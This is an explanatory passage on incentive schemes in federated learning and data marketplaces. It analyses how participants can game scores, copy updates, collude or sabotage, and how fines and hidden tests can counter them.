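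They measure a system's vulnerability as the largest gain in score that a participant can get per unit of real value lost. Suppose a hospital can tune its update to a public set of test scans, raising its score on them by 10 points while making the model 2 points worse on other patients. If the server also uses a hidden set, on which the hospital loses those 2 points, and weights the two sets equally, the tuning still raises the overall score by 4 points. The tuning lowers the overall score only when the public set counts for less than a sixth of the total.

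In simulations and a federated image-recognition test, Kim and colleagues found that some rules lead to stable outcomes with high scores but poor real performance. They recommend combining public and hidden tests, and directing a limited audit budget at the participants most able to manipulate their scores. Penalties that are too weak let gaming continue, while those that are too harsh discourage harmless cooperation and can set off a wave of departures. Because these were simulations, they show that gaming can benefit participants but not how common it is.

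Participants can raise scores based on agreement by copying. In training over many rounds, each participant can work out the previous round's average update from the change in the shared model and submit it as its own contribution. If the right direction for the model has barely changed since, the copied update will be closer to the new average than an honest one, because averaging has already removed most of the random error. With a hundred participants per round, the copier's fine under the formula from Dorner and colleagues would be about a fiftieth of an honest participant's, and the copier would make money because the server shares out the fines. Their proofs do not rule this out, because they consider only participants who add noise to genuine updates. The scheme by Chen and colleagues prevents this copying by having participants submit their data before they see anyone else's.

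### Outliers, colluders and saboteurs

Checking data by comparison makes unusual data look suspicious, even when they are real. Suppose the clinic's healthy patients have readings around 40 and its unwell patients have readings around 65, with an overall average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If the clinic fined patients in proportion to the squared distance between their reading and the average, unwell patients would pay about 36% more on average than healthy ones, even if everyone reported truthfully.

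Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that although their fines average zero across honest participants, some would pay large amounts through bad luck. Participants who expect their data to be unusual might stay out, although a model may need such data to work well for everyone. Dorner and colleagues advise keeping fines as low as possible and using them only between firms, not for individuals.

Collusion is a further danger. If a large enough group of participants all submit the same false value, a distance D from the truth, while everyone else reports the truth, they can move the average towards that value.

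| Share of participants colluding | Squared distance of colluders from the average | Squared distance of honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 D² | 0.01 D² |
| 40% | 0.36 D² | 0.16 D² |
| 60% | 0.16 D² | 0.36 D² |

When colluders make up more than half of the participants, honest participants pay fines to them. Methods that filter out false updates by majority fail at the same point. Collusion is easier when there are fewer participants to compare. In the marketplace with two contributors, the two could agree on the same invented average. The difference between their reports would be zero, so the first contributor would save the 0.10 cost of collecting data and would receive about 100 more than an honest contributor could expect. One person could do the same by controlling both accounts.

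Rewards and fines also fail with someone who does not care about them. In the scheme by Chen and colleagues, a saboteur could submit ten numbers ten standard deviations from the truth. The aggregator would send back very noisy data, but the saboteur has no use for the data. The false numbers would shift the other participants' estimates by about 0.1, adding 0.01 to their squared error, which is as much error as they would have had in total working alone.

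Besides fines, Dorner and colleagues proposed a scheme without money, in which the server sends noisier results to participants whose messages look suspicious. They later found a gap in their theorem about this scheme during an attempt to check the paper's results with a language model and Lean, a program for verifying proofs. A participant who ignores the server's result and relies entirely on its own data can send messages with unlimited noise, which leaves its own error unchanged while everyone else's grows without bound. The corrected theorem holds only for participants who want to improve their own estimate at least a little.

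Fines deter more participants, because they work on anyone who minds losing money, including a rival with no interest in the result. But the fine has to grow with what a participant gains from doing damage. If an outsider pays a participant ten times what a rival would gain from the same damage, C has to be ten times as large, and honest participants with unusual data then pay ten times as much too. No fine works on an anonymous account that nobody can bill. Dorner and colleagues therefore present their fines as an addition to methods that limit the effect of false updates.
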